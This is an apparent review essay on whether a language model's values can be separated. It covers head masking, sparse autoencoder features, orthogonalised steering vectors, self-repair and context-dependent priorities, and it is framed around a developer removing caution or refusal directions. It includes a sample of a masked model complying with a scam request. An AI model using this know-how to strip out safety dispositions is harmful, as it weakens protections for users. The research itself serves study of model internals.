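| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The value heads for the first four qualities clearly matter more than random heads, and this held for honesty in every model. In Qwen3-8B, masking the value heads for honesty lowered it from 0.68 to 0.21, while masking random heads lowered it to 0.57. Complexity and verbosity do not seem to depend on a small set of heads.

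But random masking also does a lot of damage, though the paper calls it marginal. It lowered the Llama model's honesty by 20 points, over 40% of the loss from masking the honesty heads. On a second set of harmful requests, harmlessness fell from 0.48 to 0.28 with random heads masked and to 0.22 with the harmlessness heads masked, so most of that drop had little to do with which heads the researchers chose. In Yi-1.5-9B, masking the harmlessness heads lowered harmlessness on JailbreakBench slightly less than random masking did on average over five selections, leaving it at 0.37.

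Ma and colleagues also measured how masking the heads for one quality affected the others. In the Llama model, masking the harmlessness heads lowered honesty and helpfulness too, compared with masking random heads. Masking the heads for any one of the three qualities affected the other two, but usually less than masking their own heads did. Ma and colleagues attribute this to heads that the qualities share. Harmlessness and honesty share about four times as many heads as two random sets of the same size would.

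This is evidence against the premise that removing one value's part doesn't weaken the others. But the scores come from separate tests, so they don't show whether the balance between honesty and helpfulness shifted. The losses may partly reflect worse writing. The judge saw each answer without its question and had to say whether it was honest or helpful, and a garbled answer could easily be judged neither. In the paper's example of a response with harmlessness masked, Qwen3-8B complies with a request to design a lottery scam but repeats the same sentence until the text breaks off.

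One person checked the judge by labelling only 50 answers for harmlessness and 50 for honesty. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.88 for harmlessness but only 0.62 for honesty. Nobody checked the judgments of helpfulness or coherence.

The losses are also hard to reconcile with the paper's test on ordinary text, where masking did not change the prediction error. Random masking lowered the model's share of coherent answers from 0.79 to 0.69, so it should also have made the model at least slightly worse at predicting text. Perhaps the masks were not active in the test on ordinary text.

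The choice of labels can also change which heads count as the value heads. When the researchers used a stricter definition of an incoherent answer, the new ranking of heads for coherence correlated with the old one at only 0.24. Masking the new top heads raised coherence from 0.79 to 0.85, whereas masking the old ones had lowered it to 0.22. The heads for helpfulness were much more stable. So whether a value has an identifiable part in the network, and which part it is, may depend on which reasonable definition is used.

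A developer could try to limit the side effects by masking fewer heads, but this may leave the value largely in place. In the Llama model, masking the top 10% of helpfulness heads lowered helpfulness only to 0.71, while masking the top 15% lowered it to 0.34.

### Sparse autoencoder features as smaller units

An attention head may be too large a unit for removing a single value. Within the heads that harmlessness and honesty share in the Llama model, their directions are almost perpendicular, with an average angle of 94 degrees. Projecting out the harmlessness direction at that angle would remove about 0.4% of honesty's contribution, while masking the head removes nearly all of it. For helpfulness, whose direction is closer to that of harmlessness, the loss would be about 19%. Removing directions instead of whole heads would therefore avoid much of the damage to honesty, but less of the damage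 to helpfulness.

Sparse autoencoders, which Khindkar and Povarova used to suppress two kinds of refusal separately, promise still smaller units. They approximate the activations h as a sum of feature directions dⱼ, each with a strength zⱼ:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + constant

Because m is much larger than the number of dimensions, the autoencoder can in principle undo superposition. Setting a feature's strength to zero removes it. Some researchers hope to find similar units, often called parameter components, in a model's weights, but the experiments below all use features of activations.

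Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of how specific such features are. Researchers at the company had found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet and chose 29 related to social bias and political views. They added multiples of each feature's direction, with strengths from −20 to 20, and gave the model multiple-choice tests. Between −5 and 5, the model's general knowledge stayed nearly intact for all 29 features. Beyond that range, it deteriorated sharply.

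Within this range, some features had large effects outside their apparent subject. Raising the strength of a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the selection of anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but also increased the selection of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature specifically about immigration changed the selection of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. The abortion feature did not appear to be active in texts about immigration, so its effect on immigration answers was not evident from the examples of text that activate it.

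Anthropic suggests that the concepts may be correlated, which seems plausible, since people who hold one of these views often hold the other. If so, a smaller unit does not solve the problem, because the overlap comes from the concepts' meanings, not from superposition. The study is limited because it covered a tiny fraction of the features, estimated each probability from ten samples, and tested steering rather than removal. Some results were more favourable. For example, strengthening a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered the age bias score by 17% without reducing accuracy on the same test.

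Results in a small model, Phi-3 Mini, were similarly mixed. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering features for refusal made the model refuse harmless requests more often and lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question in the recall and reasoning tests, so refusals can't explain the lower scores. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) uses such features to steer the Big Five traits one at a time. Its researchers expected the other four traits to change as well, but left the measurement to later work.

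A larger autoencoder often divides one concept among several narrower features, which researchers call feature splitting. Anthropic thought a larger autoencoder might give cleaner features, but a developer would then have more of them to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used a standard test in Gemma-2-2B that looks for the smallest set of features that can change which country the model gives for a city without changing its answers about the city's language and continent. The search selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features, or 4% to 20% of the autoencoder's features, depending on the type of autoencoder. Many were probably specific to a few cities, since only 1,167 of the 2,828 were active in at least eight contexts, but honesty is surely a broader concept than a city's country and may also involve many features.

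Hoang and colleagues then removed single features in many contexts and recorded how the scores of the possible next tokens changed. Few features had one consistent effect. Features tied to stored facts usually had several distinct effects, while features tied to operations on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word, had effects that varied widely. The study did not test dispositions such as caution, but caution's effect depends heavily on the request, so its features might well behave more like those for copying.

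They also review evidence that autoencoders may not find the right units. Korznikov and others found that autoencoders with frozen random parts detected and edited concepts about as well as fully trained ones. Cui and others conclude from a theoretical analysis that sparse autoencoders fully recover the true features only if those features are extremely sparse. This is a particular problem for values such as helpfulness, which is active on nearly every request. Under superposition, that frequency should give helpfulness a clean direction, but it may also make helpfulness harder for an autoencoder to isolate.

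One reported success in removing a concept may have depended heavily on the choice of concept. Researchers deleted gender-related features from a system that infers professions from short biographies, which made the system less biased. The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task is too simple to validate the method, because features for specific tokens are enough to solve it. An answer's honesty can't be detected from a short list of words the way gender in a biography can be detected from words like "she" and "his".

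Side effects are at least partly predictable. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added 300 features, one at a time, in each of four models and counted how many features in a later layer changed noticeably. A direction with many close neighbours should disturb more later features, by the same linear approximation as in the earlier theorem about small interventions. This crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2 small, but other properties were better predictors in other models. In Pythia-70M, for example, a feature's direct effect on the next token predicted side effects better.

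Duan used these measurements to pick features likely to steer cleanly and tested them on new text. In GPT-2 small, the chosen features had more consistent effects and fewer side effects than those predicted to be messy. In Llama-3.1-8B, they had fewer side effects, but their effects were not more consistent. When Duan switched from a Llama autoencoder with 32,000 features to one with 128,000, the predictions still worked, but using them to select features became less reliable.

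Choosing clean features helps someone who can pick among many ways to steer a model, but a developer who wants to remove caution has to remove the features that produce it, including those in crowded regions. The predictions are more useful to that developer as a guide to which removals need the most testing, though Duan only added features.

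## Interactions between directions that do not overlap

Smaller units can reduce the overlap between values, but even perpendicular directions can affect each other. Projecting out one direction leaves the components along perpendicular directions unchanged at that layer, but later layers can compute results that depend on both directions jointly. Separability also requires later layers to add up the values' contributions, which no choice of angles between directions guarantees.

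### Normalisation, gates and attention

Before a layer reads the residual stream, a language model rescales it. Many models use a method called RMSNorm, which divides the activations z by their typical size and multiplies each number by a fixed gain:

RMSNorm(z) = Gz / σ(z), where σ(z) = √(mean of zᵢ²)

Suppose helpfulness, caution and honesty have perpendicular directions, with components of 3, 4 and 1. Ignoring constants, normalisation divides each component by their combined length, √(9 + 16 + 1) = 5.10, which gives 0.59, 0.78 and 0.20. If a developer projects out caution, the length falls to √10 = 3.16, and the other two normalised components rise to 0.95 and 0.32, even though neither direction overlaps with caution. Both rise by the same factor, so their ratio is still 3 to 1.

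Normalisation can therefore make a model more decisive without changing its priorities. If the log-odds of complying equal helpfulness minus honesty, they rise from 0.39 to 0.63 after the removal, and the probability of complying rises from 0.60 to 0.65. The ratio of helpfulness to honesty can change only if a later step is nonlinear. For example, if a later component does not respond to readings below 0.25, honesty has no effect on it before the removal and a small effect afterwards.

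In real models the rescaling is usually much smaller, because a single direction or component accounts for little of the total length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the output of one attention head in a small model, Pythia-160M, with its output on unrelated text. On the tokens where the head mattered most, the final activations became shorter about 91% of the time, but the paper gives 2% as a typical change.

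A gate can change the ratio directly. In many recent language models, the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, multiply two sets of numbers computed from the same input, so one set controls how much of the other passes through. Suppose such a layer multiplies honesty's component by 0.4 + 0.15c, where c is the component of caution. When c is 4, the factor is 1 and honesty's component is unchanged. Removing caution sets c to 0 and lowers the factor to 0.4, so the ratio of helpfulness to honesty rises from 3:1 to 7.5:1. A layer like this could produce the dependence assumed earlier, where 0.6 of honesty's weight came from caution.

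An ordinary neuron can do something similar without multiplication. If it adds the components of honesty and caution, subtracts 4 and replaces negative results with zero, its output is 1 when both values are active. Removing caution makes the output 0, so honesty no longer has any influence through that neuron.

Removing one value can change the balance among the others by changing which information attention brings to a token. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and copies information from the tokens in proportion to their shares. Suppose there are only two earlier tokens, and one carries the user's opening request for a frank answer. If the head gives that token a score of 2 and the other a score of 0, the request gets a share of 0.88. If the whole score of 2 came from caution, removing caution lowers the share to 0.50.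 The head then copies less of the information that supports honesty, while the information that other heads copy in support of helpfulness stays the same.

One component of a model can change what another attends to, as in a well-studied example from GPT-2 Small. Three "name mover" heads in that model complete certain sentences by copying a person's name from earlier in the text. *Copy Suppression* (2023) switched them off and found that the contributions of all the later heads changed, because the name movers had influenced how much those heads attended to names. These heads handle names rather than values, but the mechanism would work the same way for values.

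### Representational independence

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether perpendicular directions are independent. They took the usual refusal direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and searched for a second direction perpendicular to it that also influences refusal. They then projected out one direction throughout the network. To measure how strongly the other was still expressed, they computed its cosine similarity with the activations at the last token, at every layer, for 128 harmful requests.

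In the later layers, removing either direction reduced the expression of the other. The directions were perpendicular by construction, so the effect must have come from how the layers processed the changed activations.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition. Let x be the activations at some layer in the intact model, and let x₋ᵤ be the activations at the same layer when u has been projected out at every layer. Directions u and w are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at each of them,

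cos(x, w) = cos(x₋ᵤ, w) and cos(x, u) = cos(x₋w, u)

Two directions can fail the test even if no layer has combined them, because cosine similarity divides by the length of the activations. In the example with components 3, 4 and 1, removing caution shortens the activations, which raises the similarity to helpfulness from 0.59 to 0.95. This effect can't explain the result for refusal, because there the similarity fell.

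The researchers then searched for directions that satisfy the condition by penalising any change in these similarities. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, they found a direction that influences refusal and barely interacts with the usual one. They repeated the search several times, requiring each new direction to be independent of the earlier ones. Each still influenced refusal more than a random direction, but later ones had less influence. Either the search became harder with every added requirement, or the model has only a limited number of such directions. Removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests that they act through partly separate mechanisms.

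This is quite encouraging for removal, because it shows that developers can search for independent directions instead of hoping that perpendicular ones are independent. For example, they could look for a caution direction whose removal doesn't change how strongly honesty is expressed. But all the directions in this study belong to a single disposition, refusal, so they may be more likely to interact than directions for two different values. The condition also covers only how strongly each direction is expressed, so it would miss a gate that reduces honesty's effect on the answer without changing the component along honesty's direction.

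### Perpendicular personality vectors

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) asked whether making trait directions perpendicular stops steering on one trait from changing the scores of the others. They used the Big Five traits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. For each trait, they computed a direction at every layer from texts labelled high or low on it, and combined these directions into one vector. They steered each model up and down with this vector, asked it interview questions based on a personality questionnaire, and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The effect on a trait is its score when the model is steered up minus its score when the model is steered down, so it can't exceed 4.

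They compared the original vectors with five modified sets:

- Symmetric whitening reduces all the overlaps at once. The paper describes it as a soft method, but its own diagnostics show that the resulting vectors are perpendicular.
- Greedy orthogonalisation handles one vector at a time, removing whatever it shares with the earlier ones, so the result depends on the order.
- Selective orthogonalisation does this only for overlaps above 0.5.
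- Soft projection removes half of the shared part where the overlap exceeds 0.5.
- Full orthonormalisation makes all the vectors perpendicular at once, regardless of order.

These are the results for Llama-3-8B with the original vectors and after full orthonormalisation. A negative effect means the other trait moved in the opposite direction.

| Steered trait | Target effect, original | Largest off-target effect, original | Target effect, perpendicular | Largest off-target effect, perpendicular |
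|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Steering openness changed neuroticism at least as much as it changed openness, even though the vectors were perpendicular. Across all twenty pairs of steered and unsteered traits, these vectors had an average off-target effect of about 2.2 points, compared with 3.1 for the targets. The Ministral model also showed large off-target effects, although its neuroticism hardly responded to steering.

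Bhandari and colleagues also report that answers became less fluent. With the original vectors, answers scored 5.0 for fluency when steered towards openness and 3.8 when steered away from it. After full orthonormalisation, the scores were about 4.4 and 2.8. Fluency fell most for extraversion, from 4.9 and 4.3 to 3.8 and 3.6. The scores for the original vectors come from the same group's *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, so some of the difference may come from comparing separate runs. The researchers again attribute the loss to removing structure that the traits share.

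GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, so its own associations between traits might have produced much of the result. People often think of open, agreeable people as calm, and a model trained on human writing probably makes the same connection. The decimals in the paper's tables suggest that each figure averages only eight to ten answers to questions about the steered trait. If so, the judge had to infer neuroticism from what the steered model said about, for example, its curiosity, and could easily have relied on stereotypes.

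The loss of fluency could also contribute. Answers steered away from openness were considerably less fluent than answers steered towards it, and a judge might rate clumsy text as less conscientious and more neurotic regardless of its content.

But the judge's associations probably aren't the whole explanation. After greedy orthogonalisation in the Llama model, the conscientiousness vector pointed the wrong way, so steering "up" lowered conscientiousness by 3.0 points. Agreeableness changed by only 0.2 points and neuroticism by 0.1. With full orthonormalisation, conscientiousness changed by a similar amount, but agreeableness changed by 2.6 points and neuroticism by 2.0. If the judge had simply inferred these two traits from conscientiousness, they should have changed about as much in both cases. The difference also suggests that more selective vectors exist, though extraversion still changed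 by 2.3 points after greedy orthogonalisation and the comparison rests on very few answers.

To measure the judge's contribution, researchers could have people write answers that differ in openness but not in neuroticism, then check whether the judge scores them as differing in both. They could also measure the traits through behavior that needs less interpretation, such as whether the model finishes a tedious task.

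The remaining off-target effects do not prove that perpendicular directions interact, because they could come partly from overlap with the original vectors. Full orthonormalisation makes the new vectors perpendicular to each other, but not to the old ones. When two old vectors overlap by 0.6, the new version of the first overlaps with the old first vector by 0.95 and with the old second vector by 0.32. If the later layers still read extraversion along its original direction, the new openness vector keeps about half of its former overlap with that direction.

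### Stronger corrections for overlap

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, used a correction that avoids this problem. They steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct towards one of four values in answers about climate change: accuracy, technical and economic concerns, social justice, and obligations to future generations. In a larger Llama model, the directions they computed in this way overlapped by 0.70 to 0.85. Let D contain the value directions as columns, let G be the table of their overlaps, and let w list how much emphasis each value should receive. Pan and colleagues add the vector

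DG⁻¹w

to the activations. Its dot product with each original direction equals the requested emphasis, and is zero for every value not requested. It is built from dual vectors, the same tool that gave the exact correction for the projection in the earlier three-trait example.

A judge model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose the one that emphasized a given value more. Without the correction, it chose the steered answer 55.2% of the time for the intended value and 49.4% for the others. The correction changed these figures to 56.8% and 42.9%, so the gap between the two rates, which Pan and colleagues call the net steering effect, rose from 5.9% to 14.0%. The correction also raised the net effect on questions of medical ethics and in two larger models.

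This is good evidence that overlap causes some of the interference. Perfect separability, though, would leave the other values at 50%, meaning no change. Their uncorrected average was already close to that, although increases and decreases can cancel out in an average. The correction moved it further away, so most of the improvement in the net effect came from emphasising the other values less. That may be unavoidable in a short answer, where more about one value leaves less room for the rest. The result was cleaner with a different way of computing the directions, where the intended value rose from 53.3% to 57.5% while the others stayed at about 49.5%. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that text generation is nonlinear and that some interference may remain.

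Some interference remained between directions that hardly overlapped to begin with. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered two traits at once in Llama 2 7B Chat. They changed the strength of one trait and measured how much the log-odds of choosing an answer that shows the other trait varied. For strongly correlated pairs, the standard deviation of these log-odds was 1.51 with ordinary steering. It fell to 0.83 when they corrected for overlap and set each trait to a chosen level instead of adding a fixed amount.

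The directions for wealth-seeking and for myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, had an overlap of only 0.028, but changing myopia still affected the wealth-seeking score. The score varied with a standard deviation of 0.57 under ordinary steering and 0.22 under the new method. Setting the levels without correcting for overlap gave almost the same figure as the new method, so the correction contributed little to the improvement for this pair. The remaining variation may come from an interaction or from a direct effect of the myopia vector on wealth-seeking. It may also reflect general disruption, because the tests went up to twice the strength at which the vectors worked best.

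Ogasawara and colleagues also give an example of a removal that someone might plausibly attempt. Subtracting a sycophancy vector lowered the sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0, but it also lowered warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding a warmth vector at the same time raised warmth only to 30.0. With the correction for overlap, warmth reached 42.0 or 43.0, depending on the version of the method, and sycophancy was 51.5. The model was still much less warm than before the removal. The researchers suspect that many of their examples showed both traits, so each vector may have included some of the other trait from the start.

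In other cases, correcting the direction made no difference. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) studied what happens when a user challenges an answer. A model may cave by giving up a right answer, or correct itself by giving up a wrong one. In Qwen3-4B, steering against caving reduced it from 6.1% to zero, but also reduced correction from 13.8% to 1.5%. The trade-off remained after the researchers removed the component that this direction shared with the corresponding direction for wrong answers. This fits a single tendency to change answers under pressure, in which case no choice of direction would separate caving from correction. Two other models in the study gave little evidence either way, because the direction had at most a weak effect in them. Vennemeyer and colleagues, however, separated agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones, so the result may depend on the model and on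 which behaviours are compared.

However, perpendicular signals can persist through several layers. *GEMS* (2026) took three directions that overlapped by 0.74 to 0.87, made them perpendicular, and added them at different strengths. All three were still present in later layers, in the intended order of strength. This is a fairly weak test of independence, because one signal can change the size or effect of another without changing their order.

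### Compensation by later components

Removing a component can also cause later components to compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. They first noticed it in GPT-2 Small's name-copying task, where "backup" heads took over the copying when researchers switched off the name-mover heads.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how much later layers compensate for a change to an earlier one in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. They then compared the layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred answer with how far that score fell. When they replaced the output of attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers made up for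 about 70% of the lost contribution.

Two processes were responsible for the self-repair. A later attention layer contributed more to the answer than before, and late feedforward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. *Copy Suppression* found the second kind of process in attention too, where two heads that normally suppress a name accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the name-copying task.

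Rushing and Nanda replaced single attention heads on ordinary text and found self-repair across many models, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than was lost on another. Normalisation alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda describe this figure as only a rough guide. Small groups of neurons also contributed, but the groups varied from prompt to prompt.

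It is unclear why this repair happens. Each layer may refine the prediction made so far, so if one head doesn't make a needed change, the signal that it is needed is still there for a later head. Rushing and Nanda consider this explanation speculative, and warn that some apparent repair may be a side effect of giving the network activations that did not occur in training.

Later components can hide the effect of a removal by compensating for it. In the earlier example, caution had a weight of 3, and removing it raised the log-odds for the risky request A from −1 to 2. If later components restored 70% of caution's contribution, the log-odds would reach only −0.1, and the probability of complying would be 0.48 instead of 0.88. The developer might conclude that the removed component had little to do with caution. A test of honesty on this model might then find no change only because most of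 the caution remained.

Compensation can also spread the effect of a removal to other values. Suppose a late layer weakens every objection to a request whenever caution is strong, much as the late feedforward layers push down a leading answer. Without caution, the layer no longer weakens honesty, whose weight rises from 1 to 1.5. This lowers the probability of complying with the request for an exaggerated cover letter from 0.73 to 0.62, although the developer never changed honesty directly. The self-repair studies measured scores for facts and names, so nobody knows how often this happens with values.

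Projecting out a direction at every layer prevents later components from compensating by writing along that direction, but they can still use other directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions, which suggests that a disposition can affect the answer through more than one direction.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied how four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters respond to steering. When they fed the models artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as natural ones, successive layers gradually made these behave more like activations from real text. The feedforward layers seem to cause most of this change. The researchers describe natural activations as lying in many separate basins, regions that draw in nearby activations. In Llama 3 8B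 Instruct, refusals and compliant answers lie in different basins, and moving a single token's activations into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

If values work the same way, a weak edit may have almost no effect because later layers correct it, while a slightly stronger one may change the answer completely. This is another reason not to extrapolate from mild steering to full removal. Removing a value could also produce activations unlike any that real text produces, and later layers might then move them towards a region with a different balance among the remaining values. Finlayson and colleagues did not test this possibility.

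A model can also recover in the text it writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself, started again and gave a better answer in 3.8% of trials, while the four smaller models did so in under 1%. Telling the 70B model to get back on track if it went off-topic raised its rate to 14.8%. An unsteered model also corrected itself when its answer began off-topic, which means that much of the recovery is a response to the text already written. The experiment steered topics, not values, but a suppressed value might also return partway through an answer, so removal is worth testing on long answers.

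Researchers can separate compensation from the direct effect of an edit by recording the outputs of all the later components in the intact model, then making the edit while holding those outputs fixed. Any change that remains is the direct effect. If they make the same edit without holding the outputs fixed, the difference in results comes from later components responding to the edit. Holding only the normalisation factors fixed shows how much of that difference they cause. If the balance between helpfulness and honesty shifts only when the outputs are not held fixed, the shift comes from how later components respond to the loss of caution, so choosing a cleaner direction is unlikely to prevent it.

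## Priorities that change with context

In the examples so far, each value had the same weight in every request. A real model might give honesty a large weight in a medical consultation and a small one in a role-playing game. It would then have several balances between honesty and helpfulness, and all of them would have to survive the removal of caution. Researchers disagree about whether large models have one set of priorities or many.

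### One ranking of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that larger models come closer to having a single set of priorities. They tested whether a model's choices fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the model prefers. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models to choose the outcome they preferred from a pair, answering only "A" or "B". Each model saw the options in both orders, and the results were combined.

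Their statistical model treats the utility of outcome x as normally distributed, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that a language model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the language model should choose x 84% of the time. The better one set of means and variances predicts the choices, the more they look like the product of a single ranking.

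Larger models had more decisive preferences, and a utility function fitted them better. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. Tossing a coin for each pair would give 25%, so these models' preferences are not random.

But a consistent ranking doesn't show that the values behind it combine by addition. Any rule that gives each outcome a number and ranks outcomes by that number avoids cycles, including a rule that multiplies honesty by caution. A model could therefore rank outcomes consistently even if the weight it gave honesty depended entirely on caution.

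The test also used only one setting, a bare survey question. If a model had one ranking for casual conversation and another for professional work, the survey might reveal only one of them. To test whether the ranking is stable, researchers could present the same pairs at the end of different conversations and fit a utility function to the choices in each.

A common objection to forced choices is that a model has to pick an option even when it has no preference. The usual reply is that it will then pick each option about half the time over many repetitions, which the statistical model correctly treats as indifference. That seems right for true indifference, but a model that always picks the first option also comes out at 50% once results from both option orders are combined. Combining different settings could hide opposite preferences in the same way, so a researcher looking for context-dependent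 values has to analyse each setting separately.

### Values that depend on the situation

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who also supervised the maze project, start from the opposite assumption. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes their view that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Suppose someone tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile is rewarding and strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. Over time, this creates a shard that favours friendly behaviour in similar situations. Pope and Turner compare the interaction between active shards to bidding, with each shard favouring the plans that used to lead to its reward.

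Shard theory was developed to describe people, and its account of human learning is incomplete. Bose (2024), in *Shard Theory*, found that the theory's emphasis on context resembles established forms of learning such as conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less tied to the contexts in which they were learned. For instance, a person who adopts a general rule against lying may apply it in situations that never involved a reward. The theory would also have to be extended to language models, and it's not obvious which parts of a network would count as a shard.

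The maze network fits the theory fairly well. The cheese's influence on the network depended on where the cheese was, and a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place.

The two positions can be put into the same formula by letting the weights depend on the setting c:

log-odds = w₁(c)s₁ + w₂(c)s₂ + … + wₙ(c)sₙ

If the weights are the same in every context c, the model has one set of priorities. If they vary, a single utility function can still describe the model's choices, as long as each outcome includes the context in which it occurs. But the trade-offs in that function would differ between contexts, as shard theory predicts. The important question for removing a value is how much the weights vary, and counting preference cycles within one context doesn't measure that.

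### How consistent the answers are

An older study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), varied the questions more widely. It tested models of the time, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o, with about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. GPT-4 generated the questions, and the researchers checked them. The researchers compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations into English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

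The inconsistency measure is 0 if the model gives the same probabilities each time and about 0.46 if it switches completely between supporting and opposing something. On related questions about the same topic, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model averaged 0.19, compared with 0.29 for 84 human participants. However, the researchers had probabilities for the models but recorded only a yes or no for each person's answer. An undecided person who changes from a weak yes to a weak no therefore counts as completely reversing, which makes people look less consistent than models.

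Scores also varied widely between topics, which the average does not show. The Llama 3 chat model scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. The base version, which had not been trained as an assistant, scored more evenly, at about 0.2 and 0.1. In general, chat models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics.

Constant weights could produce the euthanasia result, so it doesn't establish that the model's priorities change from question to question. Suppose respect for a patient's choice and protection of life both have a weight of 30. If the first value scores 0.2 higher than the second on one question, the log-odds of support are 6 and the probability is above 0.99. A related question that reverses this small difference brings the probability below 0.01. When two strong values nearly balance, a small change in their scores can therefore reverse the model's answer without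 any change in the weights. The related questions also aren't equivalent, since someone can oppose euthanasia morally and still want it to be legal.

Measuring the weights requires conflicts between the same two values in different settings, with the strength of each consideration held as constant as possible. Moore and colleagues mostly measured a model's stance on one topic at a time. In a separate experiment, they added the name of a value, such as "universalism", to questions from a standard values questionnaire. Names of unrelated values affected the answers more than the name of the relevant one, so naming a value did not reliably make a model give it more weight.

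### Values with and without a request

Later researchers had more success with fuller prompts and with activations. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the values a model expresses unprompted with those it expresses when prompted to. They used the ten basic human values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, security and achievement.

They generated answers to 26,334 real user queries relevant to these values, first with an empty system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and then with one that described a value to prioritise. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers used the difference in average activations between the two groups to get an unprompted and a prompted direction for each value.

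The two directions for the same value overlapped in every layer, but they weren't identical. To see what the rest of each direction does, Han and colleagues removed from each one its projection onto the other. They added the original and the reduced vectors to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how much the target value's score rose. These are averages over ten values and five languages:

| Vector added | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Written answers, 10-point scale |
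|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, shared part removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, shared part removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted vector kept about three quarters of its effect without the part the two vectors share, while the unprompted vector kept about a quarter. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that prompted values involve an additional mechanism. In written answers, though, both vectors kept about half their effect. The prompted vector's extra strength may therefore mostly affect how the model fills in questionnaires.

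Part of the prompted direction for benevolence also seems to concern following instructions rather than benevolence. When Han and colleagues subtracted each value's unprompted direction from its prompted one, the differences were similar across the ten values, with an average overlap of 0.476. Adding the average difference also made the model follow instructions better in tasks that had little to do with values, such as translating with a specified grammatical gender.

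This matters for removal because many trait directions come from answers to explicit instructions, including the personality directions that Feng, Zhao and colleagues computed and the 240 behind the Assistant Axis. Suppose a developer computes a caution direction this way and projects it out. The model may keep some of the caution it shows unprompted but respond less to a system prompt that tells it to be honest, because the projection also removed part of its tendency to follow instructions. Honesty would then lose weight only in products whose system prompts call for it, so a test without a system prompt would miss the change.

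Han and colleagues also wrote dilemmas in which two values conflict and had GPT-4o-mini compare steered answers with unsteered ones. Both kinds of vector made the answers favour the target value more, and vectors from English text were only moderately less effective in other languages. This suggests that at least part of a value's representation carries over across contexts. It doesn't show that the balance among values carries over, because the researchers were strengthening one side of each dilemma.

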